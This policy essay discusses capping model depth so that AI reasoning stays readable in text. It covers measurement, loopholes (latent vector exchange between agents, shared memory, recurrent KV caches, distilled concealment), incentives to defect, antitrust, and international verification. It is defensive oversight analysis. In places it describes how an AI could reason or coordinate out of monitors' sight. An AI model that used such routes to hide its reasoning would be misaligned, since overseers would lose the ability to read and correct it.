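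Redwood calculates a depth of 1,954 for the smaller Gemma model, less than half of Google DeepMind's figure, mostly because it lets each elementary operation do more. A law would therefore have to specify how to calculate depth. It could also set the limit as a multiple of the depth of a named open model, since much of the difference between methods would then cancel out.

### Where a cap could sit

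According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and it would be surprising if any company's private model had more than twice that. A cap of 50,000 would therefore probably allow every current model. It would let the 120-layer model in our example pass its vectors through only four steps before writing something (4 × 11,160 = 44,640). Even a cap of a million would allow only 89 steps. The exact number hardly matters for legislators who want to stop full recurrence, because the designs they fear are so much deeper than ordinary models.

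It matters much more for looped transformers. Under a cap of 50,000, a company could add loops to the 180-layer model until it had the equivalent of 537 layers. The experts Geoffrey Irving consulted would consider that a fake bound. A cap of 20,000 would stop the company at 215 layers, but it would soon interfere with ordinary models too. Redwood estimates that the depth of ordinary transformers would grow about 22% a year if past trends in training continued. At that rate, an ordinary model that starts at 16,740 would pass 20,000 within a year and 50,000 in five and a half years.

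Two limits would work better than one. A model above the lower limit would have to pass a monitoring test before anyone used it, and nobody could train a model above the higher limit. Regulators could raise the lower limit as ordinary models grew, without allowing full recurrence.

GPT-4 would be a poor reference point for either limit. Redwood thinks OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models and still be within Pachocki's factor of two.

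Regulators would also need the power to make exceptions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, runs a simple balancing calculation twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run adds about 100 steps, for a total of about 12,200 (61 × 2 × 100). But each calculation takes in only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it could hardly conceal a plan. Redwood Research calls the high total a flaw in its own definition. Regulators could exempt a case this clear, but other companies would surely argue that their extra steps were harmless too.

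### What a cap would miss

A cap on depth would do little to restrict wider models. If the vectors in our 120-layer model doubled in length to 32,768 numbers, each layer would contribute 97 steps instead of 93, an increase of about 4%. But the model could have roughly four times as many parameters and be much better at solving problems in one pass. Better training could also improve one-pass problem-solving without adding depth. Redwood mentions a method that teaches models to do several written steps in a single pass, which leaves Redwood's measure of depth unchanged.

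Theory still gives a reason to care about depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite evidence that, if some widely believed conjectures are true, shallow circuits can't solve certain planning problems however much computation they do in parallel. A wide but shallow model should therefore still have to write down some long plans. But lawmakers can't derive a cap on layers from this theory, because it doesn't establish how many a model would need to plan a particular crime.

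A cap can preserve a model's need to write out its reasoning, but it can't make that writing honest. Under Redwood Research's rule, a garbled or misleading chain of thought still counts as readable as long as the model learned its words from people. Redwood chose this deliberately, partly because a company can't know before training how clear the text will be. Requiring clean English would also encourage companies to train models to produce text that looks good.

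Redwood also worries about companies that train a shallow model on the outputs of a deep one. The shallow model might pick up skills it could not have developed by itself, including concealment. The law would have to make companies disclose this training, since the finished model would pass any test of its own depth.

Depth is also a poor measure of latent communication. Suppose 1,000 agents, each with 120 layers, work in parallel and send their vectors to another agent. The longest path is only 120 + 120 = 240 layers, but the group has done about 1,000 times as much unread computation as a single agent. Redwood therefore suggests also measuring the total computation that a connected group of models can do before it produces readable text. Banning agents from exchanging vectors would be simpler, and Redwood hopes developers would avoid such exchanges even if they couldn't avoid deep recurrence.

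A cap can also fail if an agent stores vectors in a memory that later agents read and add to, because the chain of opaque reasoning can then continue for months. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that in this case neither the number of layers nor the length of the text limits the depth of that reasoning.

A limit on loops per word may not be enough, even within a single task. Baert (2026), in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, points out that some looped designs save memory by letting an early loop on one word read results from a later loop on the previous word. If every word extends the chain of computation by five loops, 1,000 words extend it by 5,000, and none of that reasoning has to pass through the text. There is no evidence that Astra works this way, but it is unclear from Pachocki's statement whether he measured depth for one word or a whole task. A law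 should require measuring depth over the whole task. Both published definitions already do this, because they follow the longest path through the entire computation.

### What outsiders can learn about a secret model

Inspecting the architecture is the most reliable way to check whether a model complies with a cap. An auditor with the model's code could run Google DeepMind's software on it, with some extra work if the design used unfamiliar operations. The auditor would then have to confirm that the company runs this code, with the same number of loops, for the models its staff and customers use. Under Redwood's definition, the auditor would also need the training records, because two identical circuits can have different depths if one has learned to use its words as a code. These checks would show how much opaque reasoning the design permits, but not how much the model does.

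Auditors with less access could still learn a lot from the staff interviews that Redwood proposed. Records of what agents store and send each other would show whether they use vectors. Raw chains of thought would show whether the text had become shorter or harder to follow, but not whether a new design was responsible.

Testing a model with its written reasoning turned off requires the least cooperation. Baert gave models long chains of simple arithmetic, told them to give only the final answer, and checked that they had used no reasoning tokens. Astra could handle calculations about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. Baert then noticed that Astra could sometimes predict the result without working through every step, and wrote new versions of the problems that made this harder. Astra still did about three times as well as any other model tested.

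That is surprising for a model whose depth is supposedly within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but it doesn't reveal Astra's design. Better training could let a model use the same number of layers more fully, and a wider model could do more computation in parallel. Baert concludes only that depth, however OpenAI defines it, is a poor proxy for this ability. If such tests showed an unexplained jump, regulators would have good reason to inspect the company, but only weak evidence that it had broken a rule about architecture.

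As with Hubinger's test, the results depend on how well testers get the model to perform. Outsiders also need permission to run the tests. When Baert tried the same questions on two of Anthropic's Claude Fable models, Anthropic's system blocked the requests as suspected reverse engineering. A law that relied on outside testing would have to protect the testers.

### Why a company might break the agreement

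Suppose two companies have promised to keep their models' reasoning readable. The table shows what each would gain in a year, in invented units, with company A's gain first.

| | B keeps the promise | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A switches** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in the earlier example with five companies, each company does better by switching, whatever the other does. So both switch and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if neither had switched.

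A fine can change this. If inspectors catch a fraction q of violations and the fine is F, a company that switches alone can expect 5 − qF, so keeping the promise is better when qF is greater than 2. The fine must therefore exceed 4, twice what the company gains by cheating, if inspectors catch half of all violations, and 20 if they catch only a tenth.

Without a government to impose fines, the main penalty for breaking a promise is that the other company will switch too. If the rival finds out after a year, the company that broke its promise gains 2 points that year and loses 2 in every later year. A company facing this outcome will keep its promise if it values each year at least half as much as the one before. If the rival needs two years to find out, the company must value each year at least 71% as much as the one before. Quick detection therefore makes a voluntary promise much stronger.

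A company that is losing may not care enough about later years to hold back. Obsolete's *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control* argues that an informal taboo on less understandable models largely held until OpenAI fell behind Anthropic and reportedly broke it. In *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*, Olson also sees a commercial motive, since better models would help OpenAI sell shares to the public. Neither has evidence of what OpenAI's leaders were thinking, and Pachocki denies that the company went as far as its critics fear. But their explanation is what we would expect from the table. The temptation would be even greater for a company that thought a one-year lead would let its AI systems build their own successors, because it might never face the later losses.

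The table may also overstate the gain from switching, since companies need to monitor their own agents. If switching alone brought 2 points instead of 5, neither company would want to switch as long as it trusted the other not to. Regular, verified reports of each model's depth might then be enough without fines.

Looped transformers could fit this more hopeful version. Astral Codex Ten had Claude Fable estimate the gain from doubling a model's depth with loops, and the estimate was only 0.03 of a model generation. Full recurrence would not fit if it brought close to the tenfold gain in efficiency that some researchers expect.

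### Matching the agreement to the temptation

In their policy report, Delaney and colleagues suggest three kinds of coordination, depending on the size of the monitorability tax: voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements.

If the cost is low, companies could agree among themselves. If it is higher, a state or national government could require every sufficiently advanced model to have a monitorable chain of thought. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* adds that governments could buy only models above a certain level of monitorability. In the first table, a contract worth more than 2 points to any company that kept its promise would remove the reason to switch. Governments may not buy enough AI to offer that much, since companies would compare the contract with the whole commercial value of a better model.

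If supporters of a domestic law fear that research will move abroad or that foreign companies will take the lead, they need an international agreement. Delaney and colleagues outline verification measures that could support all three approaches, and recommend that governments start building the infrastructure before they choose one. This is good advice because nobody yet knows what developers would give up to keep reasoning readable, and training inspectors will take time whichever approach governments choose. Delaney and colleagues also ask outside researchers to develop ways of monitoring and controlling the next generation of designs in case the effort to preserve the current ones fails.

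### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

American competition law complicates the voluntary option. On September 12, Dario Amodei asked for a waiver that would let rival AI companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Nine days later, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported on a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming their paying subscribers.

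The lawsuit may fail, but companies that coordinate a slowdown still face legal risk. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a coordinated slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation, which the Sherman Act may forbid. Existing protection for joint research covers only part of what the companies want to do.

A promise not to train opaque models is narrower than a promise to slow down, since each company could still improve its models in other ways without slowing down. But it would also keep a potentially cheaper product off the market, which a customer could complain about. The companies would face less antitrust risk if they shared only their methods for testing monitorability. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 policy statement in which federal agencies said that sharing technical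 information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement offers a model for sharing safety information, but doesn't necessarily cover agreements about what companies develop or when they release it.

Officials have shown little enthusiasm for exempting AI developers from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging." Lawmakers and some smaller technology companies also worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks legitimate cooperation on safety is already legal. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern.

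A meeting is less useful than a written rule. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and had not replaced them by July, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The agencies could still review a specific proposal before the companies signed it. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still asked its contributors whether existing law could handle an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities.

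Companies could reduce the risk by having an independent auditor inspect each company's design and report only whether its depth was below an agreed multiple of an open model's. Rivals would learn whether everyone had complied without seeing how anyone's model worked. A law would avoid most of the problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't conspired with each other.

### Models that anyone can download

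Open-weight models are the easiest to check and the hardest to control. Once a developer publishes a model's design, anyone can calculate its depth. But anyone who downloads the model can also change it, as Hao and colleagues did with GPT-2, and a looped model may work when run with more loops than its developer intended.

A law could therefore require developers to measure an open model at the greatest depth where it still performs well, not just at the recommended setting. Redwood lists this as a useful figure to report. If the recommended setting were two loops but the model also worked well with 20, regulators would judge it at 20 loops.

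This wouldn't stop someone from training the model further until it could reason in vectors. But at frontier scale, such training would take a lot of computing power, so governments could focus on companies with large data centers. They could also ban cloud providers from running a modified model that exceeded the cap. A small group with its own chips would escape these rules, but it would probably have a less capable model.

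Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open models, and their designs are already diverging from the standard transformer. Redwood Research singles out Kimi-K3, along with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for its unusually high depth per layer. Kimi-K3 passes a running summary of the text, stored as vectors, from one word to the next. A computer can produce this summary in far fewer consecutive steps than full recurrence would need, so Redwood considers the increase in depth moderate. It finds the design somewhat concerning, though probably less so than adding enough layers to reach the same depth.

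An American cap could keep such models out of American products, but it couldn't stop them from running on computers in China. The cap might also cause a trade dispute if it excluded DeepSeek's model because of a harmless balancing calculation.

### Checking across borders

*On keeping chains of thought monitorable* describes an agreement between the United States and China as difficult but not impossible, if both governments decide that reading the chain of thought is important for safety and in their mutual interest. They do have a common interest, because neither would want AI agents that its own developers couldn't supervise. But each would suspect the other of using opaque models in secret.

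Governments could draw on existing proposals to build a verification system. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements, with measures that include satellite surveillance. Some set a threshold for computing power. Scher and Thiergart add in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that many such mechanisms would also work for domestic rules, which supports building them early.

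To enforce a cap on depth, inspectors would need to know what a data center's chips were computing, not just how many chips or how much computing power it had, because the same data center can train an ordinary model or a recurrent one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that might reveal this without exposing trade secrets. Countries would install special-purpose verification hardware in their data centers and create another data center, verified by both sides, to run privacy-preserving computations. For a cap on depth, the shared center could check samples of each country's work and report only whether they complied.

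Suppose a country declares 1,000 computing jobs and 10 of them break the rule. If the shared center checks 100 at random, it has about a 65% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and if it checks 300, about 97%. So inspectors could deter cheating without checking every job, provided the samples were accurate and the country had declared all its large data centers. Satellites and records of chip sales could help find undeclared ones.

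According to the same report, detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas, such as weapons, would face severe political obstacles. A first agreement would probably have to cover only models in large data centers, which would leave out some of the military systems whose reasoning other countries would most like to read.
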